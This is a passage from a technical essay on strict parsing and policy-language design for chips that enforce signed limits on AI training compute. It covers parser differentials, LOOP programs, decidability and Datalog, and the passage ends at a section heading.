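An encoding is canonical if each policy has exactly one valid file. The sample grammar fixes the order of the fields and forbids leading zeros, but it would allow the same three keys in six orders, producing six files with different hashes. If two approvers of the same policy signed different files, the chip would count one signature for each file. Requiring the keys in strictly ascending order prevents this and also excludes repeated keys.

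EverParse is a set of tools from Microsoft Research that generates parsers together with proofs of their correctness. Microsoft Research's *EverParse* defines correctness with two equations, in which serializing means turning an object back into bytes:

parse(serialize(*m*)) = *m*, for every message *m*

serialize(parse(*b*)) = *b*, for every valid file *b*

The first equation guarantees that writing a policy to a file and reading it back does not change it. The second makes the encoding canonical. If two valid files *b*₁ and *b*₂ both parsed to the same policy *m*, serialize(*m*) would equal both, so *b*₁ and *b*₂ would be the same file.

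A device can also use the second equation as a test, by serializing each parsed policy and rejecting the file if the result differs from what arrived. This makes a lenient parser stricter with little extra work, but it does not ensure that two parsers agree. If one chip read the limit `1000000` as decimal and another read it as hexadecimal, both would write back the same seven digits and accept the file, but the second chip would enforce a cap nearly 17 times as high.

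### Length fields and the Chomsky hierarchy

Many binary formats give the length of a list before the list itself. Lucas and colleagues define a length field as any construct of the form

{*xy* | *x* ∈ *L*, *y* ∈ *D*, *f*(*x*) = |*y*|}

Here *x* is the text of the number, *f* converts it to an integer, and *y* is data of exactly that length. If the number can be arbitrarily large, no context-free grammar can express this. Every sufficiently long string in a context-free language contains certain short pieces that can be repeated any number of times, and the result is still in the language. Repeating a piece of the data adds the same amount to its length each time, but repeating a digit of the number multiplies its value, so the number and the length of the data soon stop matching.

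Context-sensitive grammars can express length fields, but the known bound on recognition time for context-sensitive languages in general is exponential in the length of the input. The Chomsky hierarchy has no level for constructs like length fields, which context-free grammars can't express but which are still easy to check. Lucas and colleagues describe a newer class, the calc-regular languages, which supports length fields and can be recognized in linear time.

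Real length fields have a maximum, so a parser could in theory look each file up in a table, but Lucas and colleagues point out that the table would often have more entries than there are atoms in the universe. Momot and colleagues recommend ABNF, a grammar notation common in internet standards, and claim that its repetition rule represents length fields easily. But repetition counts in ABNF are constants, so the designer would need a separate alternative for every length, which would work for a list of up to seven keys but not for a 32-bit length.

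Hammer has a function that reads a number and then requires exactly that many items. Slides from TCIPG (2015), a research project on power grid security, apply it to Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL. An attacker could send a short message with a large stated length, and the server would reply with that many bytes, most of them from its own memory. A recognizer built with Hammer's function would have rejected the message. The slides also warn that the code that acts on parsed values can still contain mistakes.

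### A policy with two limits

Suppose somebody inserts a line into the sample policy:

```
version=7
limit=1000000
limit=9000000
key=3fa2
key=81c0
key=d95e
end
```

One lenient parser stores each field in a table as it reads, so the second limit overwrites the first and the cap becomes 9 × 10²⁶ operations. Another stops at the first line that begins with `limit=`, so it returns 10²⁶. Neither parser crashes or reports an error, and a programmer could defend either behavior.

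The strict recognizer needs no special rule to reject a duplicate limit line. The grammar allows only a key after the first limit line, so the recognizer rejects the file when it reads an l instead of a k. The chip keeps its existing policy.

Choosing a format low in the Chomsky hierarchy would not have been enough to make parsers agree on a policy's limits. Momot and colleagues list JSON, a popular text format, among those that can stay within the deterministic context-free languages. But JSON's grammar allows an object to repeat a field name, so two parsers can accept exactly the same JSON files and still read different limits from one of them. A designer who used JSON for policies would also need to check for repeated names before a library silently dropped one of the values.

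### Whether signed policies need strict parsing

One could object that a policy file is not hostile input. The chip accepts a file only if *k* authorized parties have signed it, so a file crafted by an attacker would fail the signature check.

To check the signatures, however, the chip must first parse a file that could have come from anyone, because it has to find the signatures and work out which bytes they cover. A 2015 keynote at the security conference Troopers presented BERserk, a variant of Bleichenbacher's signature forgery that appeared eight years after the original. Momot and colleagues describe another case, a 2015 flaw in NTP, the protocol that sets computers' clocks. The field that identified the cryptographic key could also mean "authentication not required", and the sender chose its value.

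Designers can make this stage very simple, for instance with seven fixed-size signature slots followed by the policy. Momot and colleagues place signature checks after parsing. For policy files, verifying the signatures over the raw bytes first may be better, because an attacker without valid signatures then never reaches the larger parser. In either order, nothing should act on the policy until both parsing and signature verification succeed.

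Attackers have also exploited genuine signatures. In the Android Master Key bugs, the program that verified an app's signature and the program that installed the app read different contents in the same package, so attackers could install something that nobody had signed. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) discusses a similar flaw in Apple's iOS called Psychic Paper. The signature on an iOS app includes a list of the app's permissions, and iOS had at least four parsers for the list's format. An attacker could use malformed comment markers to write permissions that some parsers skipped as a comment and others treated as real.

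An attacker can also deceive the people who sign. In the Shadow attack, which Ali and colleagues also cover, the attacker prepares a PDF, gets it signed and then appends an update that changes the visible text. Some viewers still reported the signature as valid. Rejecting every document that changes after signing would stop this, but Ali and colleagues think it may be too harsh because people legitimately fill in approved forms. Policy files don't need to be filled in after signing, so a chip can reject any file with bytes outside the signed part and the signature slots.

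Voting among several parties makes parser differentials more serious. With *n* = 7 and *k* = 5, five valid signatures prove that five parties signed the same bytes. If their review software uses the first limit in the sample file and the chip uses the last, five honest parties will authorize a cap nine times as high as the one they read. An attacker should have to corrupt five parties to install a bad rule, but here they would only need to corrupt whoever drafts the file.

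The simplest protection is to run the same recognizer in the review software and on the chip. Android's developers eventually did something similar, using one parser for both verification and installation. Rival states may refuse to rely on each other's code, but they could each build a recognizer from an agreed grammar. Ali and Smith explain in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* that disagreements between parsers are hard to find, partly because a parser is hard to separate from the program around it. Each component may also appear free of bugs when examined alone.

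Approvers need two grammars to produce the same parse trees as well as accept the same strings. Lucas and colleagues call this structural equivalence, and it is decidable for all context-free grammars, although plain equivalence is not. Penn State's *Parser assurance* project lists a 2025 tool that translates practical context-free grammars into visibly pushdown grammars, in which each symbol alone determines whether the parser adds to its stack, removes from it or leaves it unchanged. Both kinds of equivalence are decidable for visibly pushdown grammars. But these algorithms compare only grammars. The states would still have to show that each program implements its grammar and interprets the tree correctly, because the chip that read a decimal limit as hexadecimal could have done so from a correct parse tree.

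Strict parsing gives no protection against five parties who knowingly sign a harmful rule, or who read a rule correctly and misjudge its effects.

### How many flaws strict parsing would prevent

Momot and colleagues sort input-handling errors into seven types. The sample policy format could suffer from all of them:

| Type of error | Possible mistake with the policy file |
|---|---|
| Shotgun parsing, with checks scattered through the program | The evaluator checks the size of the limit only when it first compares it with a counter |
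| Input-handling code with unnecessary power | The parser can also run scripts |
| Language beyond deterministic context-free | One line can change how the chip reads a distant part of the file |
| Differing interpretations | Review software takes the first limit and the chip takes the last |
| Incomplete specification | No document states the unit of the limit |
| Overloaded field | `limit=0` means "no limit" |
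| Permissive processing of invalid input | The parser adds a missing `end` |

To find out how often such errors matter, they read the reports of all 47 OpenSSL vulnerabilities with public identification numbers from January 2015 to June 2016. They judged that avoiding the seven errors would have prevented 35 of them, or 74.5 percent. They attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to permissive processing. The other 12 of the 47, mostly cryptographic or concurrency problems, were outside LangSec's scope.

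The survey supports strict parsing better than it supports LangSec's emphasis on the Chomsky hierarchy, since none of the 47 vulnerabilities came from a language beyond the deterministic context-free level. The 74.5 percent figure is an estimate by advocates of the method, who decided in hindsight what a better design would have prevented. OpenSSL is built to process complicated messages from strangers, so the proportion could be much lower in other software.

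Ali and colleagues studied ten vulnerabilities and exploits from the summer of 2020. Some parsers failed to reject invalid input, and in other cases two programs read the same input differently. Five cases are the most awkward for LangSec because the input was valid and the program still mishandled it. In one, certain Android phones restarted when the owner set a correctly formatted photograph as wallpaper, because a colour calculation overflowed after the image was parsed. The phone loaded the photograph again on each restart, so it kept restarting until the owner deleted the image in safe mode.

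A grammar therefore has to accept only input that the rest of the program can handle. The sample grammar limits numbers to 18 digits so that they always fit in a 64-bit integer. Without this limit, five parties could sign a valid policy that overflowed the evaluator's arithmetic, perhaps each time the chip started. The limit doesn't prevent overflow in later calculations, such as multiplying the cap by a number of chips.

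Ali and colleagues chose newsworthy cases, so their review cannot show how common each error is. Neither they nor Momot and colleagues compared attacks on similar programs with and without strict recognizers, which would be the most direct test. Ali and colleagues reported that, as far as they knew, few developers had adopted LangSec and nobody had studied how usable its tools were.

Parser differentials persist in pickle, a Python format that AI developers use to store machine-learning models. Python includes three modules that interpret pickle files. At the 2026 LangSec workshop, Justin Applegate and Andreas Kellas presented PickleFuzzer, which generates pickle files from a grammar, runs them through all three modules and compares the modules' errors and internal states. They had to write the grammar because pickle lacked a specification. They found 14 new discrepancies, four of which could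 let a malicious file past security scanners like those on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. This kind of testing cannot prove that no discrepancies remain.

### Proven parsers in production

The best evidence that strict recognizers are practical comes from Windows. In *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*, Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues (2022) explain that typical parser generators cannot handle low-level formats, which mix arithmetic with fields that depend on one another, so programmers write these parsers by hand in languages like C. Their tool, EverParse3D, generates a parser with a proof from a description of the format.

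By 2022, EverParse's parsers had been in the Windows kernel for a year, mainly in Hyper-V, which runs several virtual machines on one computer. A malicious virtual machine can send crafted network messages to the system that hosts it. Swamy and colleagues specified nearly 100 message formats from four protocols and replaced the earlier handwritten code. About 6,000 lines of specification produced some 30,000 lines of C, and verification took 82 seconds. A policy format would be far smaller. The deployment shows that proven parsers can work in a demanding product, but not how many attacks they prevented, because we can't observe what would have happened with the old code over the same period.

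*Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) covers CBOR, a general binary data format, and CDDL, a language for describing which CBOR data an application accepts. Its tool, EverCDDL, first proves that a CDDL description is well-formed, then generates a data type with a parser and a serializer. The proofs cover memory safety, agreement with the CBOR and CDDL specifications, and the property that no message has two encodings. Designers could describe a policy file in CDDL and get most of a strict recognizer from the tool.

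In a 2025 talk, Ramananandro, one of EverParse's developers, described a process in which experts still write each specification by hand and engineers manually integrate the generated parser into existing code. If the specification is wrong, a parser proven to match it will accept the wrong files. At the 2026 workshop, Julien Vanegue of Bloomberg described preliminary experiments in which language models wrote specifications for several million lines of open-source software. He named circular dependence as a risk, since a specification derived from existing code can record the code's bugs as intended behaviour.

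### Where to put the checks

An existing program may have hundreds of functions that handle input, and checking the data in every one slows it down. At the LangSec workshop, J. Peter Brady and Sean Smith presented PAPI, a method for finding the smallest set of places that need a parser. Their analysis first identifies which parameters each function changes, then follows calls between functions and tracks which values a parser has already checked.

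In a guarantee processor, a function that passed the limit unchanged to a logging routine would need no new check. A function that multiplied the limit by the number of chips would create a new value, so PAPI would require a check before other code used it. The rule addresses part of the problem behind the Android wallpaper, where a later calculation turned valid data into invalid data. Brady and Smith evaluated the method on two open-source programs, too few to establish how much time it saves in general. The method also depends on someone writing the right grammar for each value.

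Hugo O'Connor's CBCL, from the same workshop, is a language for messages between software agents. It bears on the trouble strict recognizers have with changing formats, because agents can extend it by sending each other definitions of new message types. Every message, including the definitions, stays within the deterministic context-free languages. O'Connor used the proof assistant Lean to check rules that prevent unlimited expansion, apply declared resource limits and protect the core vocabulary.

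So far CBCL has a reference implementation with 25 test files. A similar design might let approvers add a field to the policy format without replacing the chip's firmware. The new grammar would only let the chip read the field, so approvers would still have to specify how the evaluator should use it.

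## What a language gains by not being Turing-complete

Once a recognizer has accepted a policy file, the evaluator has to apply the rules in it. Approvers want to know beforehand that it will finish quickly and what it will decide. Designers of small languages often offer "not Turing-complete" as an assurance on both points. The programmer matklad (2024), in *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer*, argues that people who use the phrase usually want other properties, which are mostly independent of Turing-completeness. Four properties matter for policies:

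- Guaranteed termination: the evaluator eventually stops, for every valid policy and every request.
- A useful bound on cost: before running a policy, one can calculate a limit on the time and memory it will need, and the device can afford that much.
- Decidable policy analysis: an algorithm can answer questions about a policy's decisions on all possible requests, such as whether a new policy allows anything the old one refused.
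- Absence of side effects: evaluating a policy returns a decision and does nothing else. It changes no stored data, sends no messages, and reads only the request and the facts supplied with it.

A bound on cost implies termination, because a program that finishes within a second does finish. Otherwise, each property can hold without the others.

For example, suppose a language has ordinary loops but only 20 bits of memory, which must hold the request, all variables and the number of the current line. Some of its programs run forever, but there are only 1,048,576 possible states, few enough for a checker to list them all and look for repetitions. So analysis is decidable even though termination isn't guaranteed. Hunt, Constable and Sahni (1980), in *On the Computational Complexity of Program Scheme Equivalence*, found the same combination in a class of abstract programs with a single variable,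 for which halting is decidable but computationally hard.

Side effects have little to do with loops. A general-purpose language with no instructions for input or output has no side effects, but its programs can run forever, and Rice's theorem applies to them. A language without any loops could include an instruction that adds a key to the list of approvers. A policy in that language would finish in microseconds and be easy to analyse, but it could still give a stranger control of the chip. Increment's *It doesn't have to be Turing complete to be useful* argues that many benefits of languages that are not Turing-complete come from how people usually implement them, not from the definition of Turing completeness.

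### A language in which every program stops

In 1967, Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs*, described LOOP, a language with only five instructions. Its registers hold whole numbers of any size, starting from zero. `X = Y` copies one register to another, `X = X + 1` adds one, and `X = 0` resets a register. `LOOP X` and `END` mark a block of lines to repeat, and the number of repetitions is whatever X held when the loop began. This program doubles X:

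```
LOOP X
  X = X + 1
END
```

If X starts at 5, the middle line runs five times and X ends at 10. If the computer checked X again before every pass, the loop would never end, since X grows each time. Every LOOP program stops because the number of passes is fixed before each loop starts.

LOOP can still compute almost anything of practical interest, including powers, prime numbers and the digits of π. matklad explains that if a program in a general-purpose language always finishes within 2^(2ⁿ) steps for an input *n*, a LOOP program can calculate that limit and then simulate the original program for that many steps. The same method works for any limit that LOOP can calculate. LOOP cannot compute some functions, such as the Ackermann function, which eventually grows faster than any function LOOP can compute, but no policy would need them.

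This much power makes termination a weak guarantee. The following program has 12 lines:

```
Y = 0
Y = Y + 1
LOOP X
  N = Y
  Y = 0
  Y = Y + 1
  LOOP N
    LOOP Y
      Y = Y + 1
    END
  END
END
```

The innermost loop doubles Y. The loop around it does this N times starting from 1, which gives 2ᴺ. The outer loop then uses the result as the next N. Y ends at 2 for X = 1, 4 for X = 2, 16 for X = 3, and 65,536 for X = 4. For X = 4, the innermost line runs 65,554 times, which takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a processor that does a billion additions a second. For X = 5, Y would end at 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has 19,729 digits. The running time in seconds would have more than 19,000 digits, while the age of the universe in seconds has 18. Approvers who tested a policy like this only with values up to 4 would not see this problem.

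One can always calculate a bound on the running time of a LOOP program from its text. Meyer and Ritchie proved that if a program has *k* instructions and its loops are nested at most *n* deep, it takes no longer than the number obtained by applying a function *f*ₙ to the largest input *k* times over. For positive *x*, the functions are:

*f*₁(*x*) = 2*x*

*f*₂(*x*) = 2ˣ

*f*₃(*x*) = 2^(2^(…^2)), with *x* twos

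Beyond that they grow even faster. Meyer and Ritchie write that a program that really needs *f*₇ "might just as well contain an infinite loop", because for inputs above two it would run for longer than the Milky Way will exist.

A 12-line program without nested loops takes at most 4,096 times as many steps as the value of its largest input. That input could be the number of operations in a training run. If it is 10²⁶, a single loop that repeats that many times would take about three billion years at a billion passes a second. For the bound to be useful, a policy's loops have to run over something short, such as a list of seven keys.

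The bound can also be far too high. If a program begins with `T = 0` and then `LOOP T`, the computer skips everything up to the matching `END`, however many loops that code contains. A checker could recognize this case, but Meyer and Ritchie proved that no algorithm can decide, for all programs with loops nested three or more deep, whether the program runs substantially faster than the bound based on its nesting. A device that limited nesting to keep evaluation fast would therefore reject some policies that run quickly.

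### Two policies that look the same

Suppose one policy allows every request. Another allows every request unless the request contains three whole numbers for which

*x*³ + *y*³ = *z*³ + 42

The mathematicians Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three numbers that satisfy the equation in 2019, after more than a million hours of computing time, so the policies are not equivalent. Each number has 17 digits, and an approver could test millions of requests without finding a difference.

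One can write a pair of policies like this for any polynomial equation. An algorithm that could decide whether any two such policies are equivalent could also decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can do this for every equation. In LOOP, multiplication and the comparison each need at most two levels of nested loops, so equivalence is already undecidable for programs with loops nested two deep. *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs* (1970) gives a proof for this class.

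Without nesting, the question becomes decidable, though it can still be slow to answer. Hunt and colleagues showed that equivalence of LOOP programs without nested loops is NP-complete, which places it among problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Beck, a computer scientist at the University of Karlsruhe, examined what happens when designers add instructions to this smaller language. Equivalence remains decidable with an instruction that subtracts one, but becomes undecidable with a further instruction that adds two registers. The reason is that a single loop can now multiply:

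```
LOOP X
  Z = Z + Y
END
```

If Z starts at zero, it ends at X times Y, so programs without nested loops can express polynomial equations too. A designer might include addition for convenience and lose the ability to check whether two programs are equivalent, although every program would still stop.

The problem also arises without loops, because a language that can multiply whole numbers of any size can state the same equations in one line. For a policy language, the choice of operations therefore matters at least as much as the ban on unbounded loops. Presburger arithmetic, which has whole numbers, addition and comparison but cannot multiply two variables, is decidable. According to Wikipedia's *LOOP (programming language)*, every function definable in Presburger arithmetic can be computed without nested loops once LOOP has an instruction to subtract one, which fits Beck's result. A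 rule that compares the total operations of several chips with a cap needs only Presburger arithmetic.

Limiting numbers to 64 bits makes every question decidable in principle, but even three such numbers have 2¹⁹² combinations, too many to try. Approvers need an algorithm that uses the structure of the rules, and a language with fewer operations gives the algorithm more structure to use.

### Stopping a program with a step budget

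Designers can also keep a general-purpose language and limit how long each program runs. matklad suggests counting steps and returning an error after, say, a billion. This guarantees termination and usefully bounds computation, because the designers choose the number. It also bounds memory if each step can add only a fixed amount.

A step limit does little to make policies easier to analyze. If a program can take a million steps and reads at most one bit in each, no run depends on more than a million bits of the request. A checker could in principle try every case, but there could be as many as 2^1,000,000 of them. If the limit instead grows with the length of the request, some questions about policies become undecidable. For any program D, a policy could simulate D for one step per byte of the request and refuse the request if D has stopped by then. This policy allows every request if and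 only if D runs forever, so an algorithm that could tell whether such a policy ever refuses a request would solve the halting problem.

A budget can also change what a policy decides. Suppose a policy permits maintenance on one day of the week. It counts days from 1 January 1970 and finds the weekday by subtracting seven until less than seven is left:

```
while day >= 7:
    day = day - 7
```

On 7 October 2026, the day number is 20,733 and the loop runs 2,961 times. With a budget of 3,000 passes, the policy would pass every test that month. On 8 July 2027 it would need 3,001 passes, and the evaluator would stop it without an answer. From that day on, the evaluator would refuse all maintenance if it fails closed (refuses whenever a check can't finish), or allow maintenance on any day of the week if it fails open. Approvers could have avoided this with a larger budget, but only if they knew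 how the number of passes would grow.

Every implementation that evaluates the policy must also count steps the same way. matklad treats identical behaviour across implementations as a separate requirement for a configuration language. On an AI chip with two guarantee processors from rival blocs, one processor might count a subtraction and a comparison as a single step while the other counted two. The processors could then reach different decisions on the same policy and lock the device down, even though both executed every instruction correctly. To prevent this, the language's specification would have to state how many steps each operation counts as, and software updates could not be allowed to change those numbers.

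### How much longer the rules become

Programs in an always-terminating language can be longer than equivalent programs in a general-purpose one. In 1967, the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that, for any always-terminating language that can express basic arithmetic, the difference can exceed any computable rate of growth. For example, some function has programs in both languages, but its shortest general-purpose program has length *n*, while every program for it in the always-terminating language is longer than 2^(2ⁿ).

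A sketch for LOOP shows where the difference comes from. Once the registers have standard names, there are finitely many LOOP programs of up to a million lines, so we can number them from 1 to *N*. For each *i* up to *N*, let *g*(*i*) be the output of program *i* on input *i*, plus one, and for larger *i*, let *g*(*i*) be zero. None of these programs computes *g*, because program *i* gives the wrong answer on input *i*. A longer LOOP program can compute *g* by storing all *N* answers in a table.

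In a general-purpose language, a programmer needs only an interpreter for LOOP, perhaps a few hundred lines long, and a few more lines to list the LOOP programs of up to a million lines and add one. Raising the limit from a million lines to 10¹⁰⁰ makes this program only slightly longer, but the shortest LOOP program for the new function has more than 10¹⁰⁰ lines.

No policy resembles *g*, which a device could calculate only by running every short LOOP program to the end, including the one that would run for longer than the universe will exist when X is 5. If a rule finishes in a known and reasonable number of steps, matklad's method of simulating those steps produces a LOOP version that is longer by about the size of an interpreter plus the encoded original rule. Blum's theorem therefore doesn't show that practical rules have to be extremely long in a language as powerful as LOOP.

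The translated rule could be very hard to read, however. Most of the text in every policy would be the same interpreter, and the rule itself would be encoded as a large number. After decoding it, approvers would still have to review the same general-purpose program they had hoped to avoid.

Writing the rule directly in LOOP is clearer, but the author has to state in advance how many passes are enough. For the weekday rule, an easy choice is to make the number of passes equal to the day number and subtract seven only if at least seven is left. On 7 October 2026 that means 20,733 passes, of which 17,772 do nothing. A reader has to check that the number of passes always suffices. With a fixed limit of 3,000 passes, the calculation for 8 July 2027 would end with 7 left over instead of 0, and the evaluator would use the wrong weekday without reporting an error.

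Even simple rules can become long in a weaker language. If a language has "and" and "or" but cannot count, the obvious way to require five signatures from seven parties is to list every group of five, which takes 21 alternatives. Requiring 15 from 20 this way takes 15,504. With addition, either rule fits on one line, and approvers are much less likely to overlook a missing group. Adding an operation can therefore make a policy easier to read without making it harder to analyse, as long as the arithmetic stays decidable.

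matklad suggests that a ban on recursion and unbounded loops might also encourage people to write simpler programs, because complicated ones would take more effort, but is not sure that it would. Whether it works for policy authors is a question about human behaviour that the theorems can't answer.

### Five kinds of language compared

In the table, a loop-free expression is a single condition such as `operations <= limit and now < expiry`. Datalog is a language of if-then rules that derive new facts from existing ones. A metered general program is written in a Turing-complete language and runs under a step limit.

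| Language class | Guaranteed termination | Useful bound on cost | Decidable policy analysis | Absence of side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | Yes | Yes, one step for each input symbol | Yes | Yes |
| Loop-free expressions | Yes, if every built-in operation stops | Yes, if every built-in operation is cheap | Yes with addition and comparison; no with multiplication of unlimited whole numbers | Yes, if no operation changes or sends anything |
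| Datalog | Yes | Often; for a fixed policy, cost grows at most as a fixed power of the number of facts | Not for equivalence in general; yes for some restricted forms | Yes |
| LOOP programs | Yes | Only if loops are shallow and the numbers that control them are small | Equivalence is undecidable once loops are nested two deep | Yes |
| Metered general programs | Yes | Yes, the budget | Impractical with a fixed budget; undecidable if the budget grows with the request | Only if the designers leave out instructions that change or send anything |

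The entries for loop-free expressions depend on the built-in operations because a short condition can run a lot of trusted code. For example, a policy might contain the single test `valid_signature(licence)`, and the evaluator would have to run hundreds of lines of cryptographic code to answer it. Policy analysis would normally treat the result as an unknown that can be true or false. It could show that the policy refuses every request without a valid signature, but not that the signature code works.

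## Datalog-style rules

Datalog came out of database research, and security researchers later adopted it for rules about who may authorize whom. Its rules can be recursive, meaning a rule can use its own conclusions as conditions, but evaluation still ends for every policy.

A Datalog fact consists of a predicate, which names a relation, and the constants it applies to. For example, `delegates(ministry, inspectorate)` records that a ministry has passed its licensing power to an inspectorate. A rule derives a new fact whenever its conditions hold. Single capital letters are variables, which can stand for any constant. This policy has three rules:

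```
may_license(X) if root(X)
may_license(Y) if may_license(X) and delegates(X, Y)
allow(C) if may_license(X) and licence(X, C)
```

A root authority may issue licences, anyone who may issue them can delegate that power, and a chip may run if it has a licence from someone with the power. Suppose the evaluator receives eight facts:

```
root(treaty_body)
delegates(treaty_body, ministry)
delegates(ministry, inspectorate)
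delegates(inspectorate, ministry)
delegates(broker, reseller)
delegates(reseller, broker)
licence(inspectorate, chip12)
licence(reseller, chip40)
```

In each round, the evaluator applies every rule to all the facts it has so far and adds the results.

| Round | New facts |
|---|---|
| 1 | `may_license(treaty_body)` |
| 2 | `may_license(ministry)` |
| 3 | `may_license(inspectorate)` |
| 4 | `allow(chip12)` |
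| 5 | None |

In round 4 the second rule also derives `may_license(ministry)`, because the inspectorate delegated back to the ministry, but the evaluator already has that fact. Round 5 adds no new facts, so evaluation stops. Chip 12 may run, but chip 40 may not, because no authorized party delegated to the broker or the reseller.

Evaluation has to stop because the rules can only recombine names that are already there. The facts contain seven names, and the rules derive two predicates with one argument each, so there are at most 14 facts to derive. Every round except the last adds at least one fact, so evaluation takes at most 15 rounds. Oso's *Is Polar Turing-Complete (and why I hope not)?* gives the general limit as *MN*ᴷ + 1 rounds for *N* names and *M* derived predicates of at most *K* arguments each.

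The result is the least fixed point of the policy. Let *T*(*I*) be the given facts plus everything the rules derive in one step from a set of facts *I*. A fixed point is a set for which *T*(*I*) = *I*, so another round would change nothing. A policy can have several. If we add to the result above that the broker and the reseller may issue licences and that chip 40 may run, the new set is also a fixed point, because the broker's and the reseller's authority each follow from the other's. The least fixed point is the one contained in all the others, and it leaves out facts supported only by this kind of circular reasoning.

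The order of the rules does not affect the result in Datalog, but it can in Prolog, a general-purpose relative. A standard Prolog system given these three rules and a question about chip 40 would keep applying the second rule, building ever longer chains of delegation, and never return an answer.

### What evaluation costs

*Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming*, a 2001 survey by Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues, distinguishes data complexity from program complexity. Data complexity measures the computing resources needed as the facts grow and the policy stays fixed, while program complexity measures those needed when the policy itself is part of the input.

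The data complexity of Datalog is polynomial, meaning that the time to evaluate a fixed set of rules grows at most as a fixed power of the amount of data. This is because an evaluator can replace the variables in each rule with constants in every possible way. The delegation rule has two variables, so a thousand names give a million versions, each easy to check. Twice as many names give four times as many versions.

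The program complexity is exponential, because an author can add variables and arguments. This policy counts in binary from 000 to 111, one number per round:

```
count(0, 0, 0)
count(X, Y, 1) if count(X, Y, 0)
count(X, 1, 0) if count(X, 0, 1)
count(1, 0, 0) if count(0, 1, 1)
```

A version with 64 arguments needs 64 rules and one fact, but it would take about 585 years to run at a billion rounds a second. Dantsin and colleagues use the same kind of binary numbering to prove that Datalog evaluation can require exponential time.

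Polynomial data complexity is useful for an AI chip because approvers can read a policy before the chip receives it, but not the facts the chip will collect later. Approvers would still have to check the policy for rules like the counter, unless the device rejected any policy with more than a few arguments per predicate or more than a few variables per rule.

### Every polynomial-time rule

Datalog has no arithmetic of its own, but it can count if the facts put things in order. Suppose the device numbers the seven approvers from p1 to p7 and supplies facts such as `next(start, p1)`, `next(p1, p2)` and `successor(0, 1)`. The following rules test for five signatures:

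```
tally(start, 0)
tally(Q, N) if tally(P, N) and next(P, Q)
tally(Q, M) if tally(P, N) and next(P, Q) and signed(Q) and successor(N, M)
approved if tally(p7, 5)
```

Here `tally(P, N)` means at least N of the approvers up to P have signed. To test for exactly five, the author would add `not signed(Q)` to the second line so the count can't skip a signature.

A general theorem explains this example. On ordered data, Datalog with negation of the given facts expresses exactly the yes-or-no questions about those facts that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time. The proof turns any such algorithm into rules. It numbers the algorithm's steps and memory cells with combinations of the ordered names, and the rules derive each cell's contents at each step from the memory contents one step earlier. Negation is necessary because plain Datalog cannot test whether a fact is absent. Dantsin and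 colleagues note that without an order, Datalog with this negation cannot express whether the number of names is even.

A policy author is therefore unlikely to need a rule that Datalog cannot express in principle, provided the device supplies the right facts. But a polynomial time bound can still be very large, and rules that encode an arbitrary algorithm would be no easier to review than the algorithm itself.

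### Comparing an old policy with a new one

Approvers often want to know whether a new policy allows anything that the old one refused. Suppose the new policy has one rule, which permits a single step of delegation:

`allow(C) if root(X) and delegates(X, Y) and licence(Y, C)`

One can answer this with invented names. Given new constants x, y and c and the facts `root(x)`, `delegates(x, y)` and `licence(y, c)`, the old policy derives `allow(c)`. The same steps would work for any real names, and extra facts cannot undo them because neither policy contains negation. The new policy therefore allows nothing that the old one refused.

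The opposite question, whether the old recursive policy allows anything the new one refuses, is harder because the old policy covers delegation chains of every length. It is decidable, but the worst-case time is doubly exponential, as in 2^(2ⁿ). Oded Shmueli proved in 1987 that if both policies are recursive, this question is undecidable, and so is whether they are equivalent.

Without recursion, an author can write each policy as a finite list of alternatives. For example, a limit of three delegations gives four alternatives, one for each chain length from zero to three steps. If neither policy has negation, the invented-names method works in both directions, and deciding whether two such lists are equivalent is NP-complete. A checker can't decide in general whether a recursive policy can be rewritten without recursion, so authors have to avoid recursion from the start.

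Even without recursion, negation makes some questions about policies undecidable again. Dantsin and colleagues report that Datalog with negation but no recursion has the same expressive power as first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary first-order formula is true in some finite structure. So no algorithm can decide, for every non-recursive policy with negation, whether the policy ever allows anything. Approvers could avoid this problem by limiting the number of names, which makes the number of cases finite, or by restricting how rules use negation.

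### Negation, arithmetic, functions and totals

Negation keeps termination, but its meaning can become unclear. Suppose a device has two guarantee processors, and each should be active when the other is not:

```
active(a) if not active(b)
active(b) if not active(a)
```

There are two consistent answers, one for each processor. Under the stable-model interpretation, both answers are possible. Under the well-founded interpretation, the status of both processors is unknown. An evaluator can finish in either case, but two evaluators that use different interpretations would reach different decisions. Designers usually avoid this by requiring stratified policies, in which the predicates can be arranged in levels so that the evaluator finishes deriving a predicate before any rule tests for its absence. Stratified Datalog always terminates, and its data complexity is still polynomial.

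Arithmetic is riskier. A comparison between values that are already in the facts creates nothing new, so it is safe. But an author who wanted to limit the length of delegation chains might write:

`depth(Y, N + 1) if depth(X, N) and delegates(X, Y)`

If the treaty body has depth 0, the ministry has depth 1 and the inspectorate has depth 2. The inspectorate's delegation back to the ministry then gives the ministry depth 3 as well, and the depths keep growing without limit. The author can fix the rule by adding the condition `N < 10`, but a language that allows recursion and unlimited addition cannot guarantee that every author will do so. Restricted combinations of recursion and whole-number arithmetic can be decidable, but they require extra rules about where numbers may appear.

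Function symbols, which build larger terms out of smaller ones, cause the same problem. With the rule `valid(endorse(C)) if valid(C)`, one valid certificate produces an endorsement, then an endorsement of that endorsement, and so on. Dantsin and colleagues define addition and multiplication in four short rules using a function symbol for "the next number". Such rules can express any polynomial equation in whole numbers, so no algorithm can always tell whether a fact follows from them, and the language is Turing-complete. If rules with function symbols are not recursive, evaluation still terminates, though it can be extremely slow.

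Aggregates, such as counts and sums, are safe if the evaluator applies them to a finished set of facts, but recursion through an aggregate is not safe. Suppose a rule allows a chip if fewer than 100 chips are allowed. With 150 candidate chips, all qualify before the rule has allowed any, and none qualify once it has allowed them all. A recursive sum can also grow without limit. If two clusters list each other as members, and each cluster's total includes its members' totals, both totals increase in every round of evaluation.

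### When a missing fact grants permission

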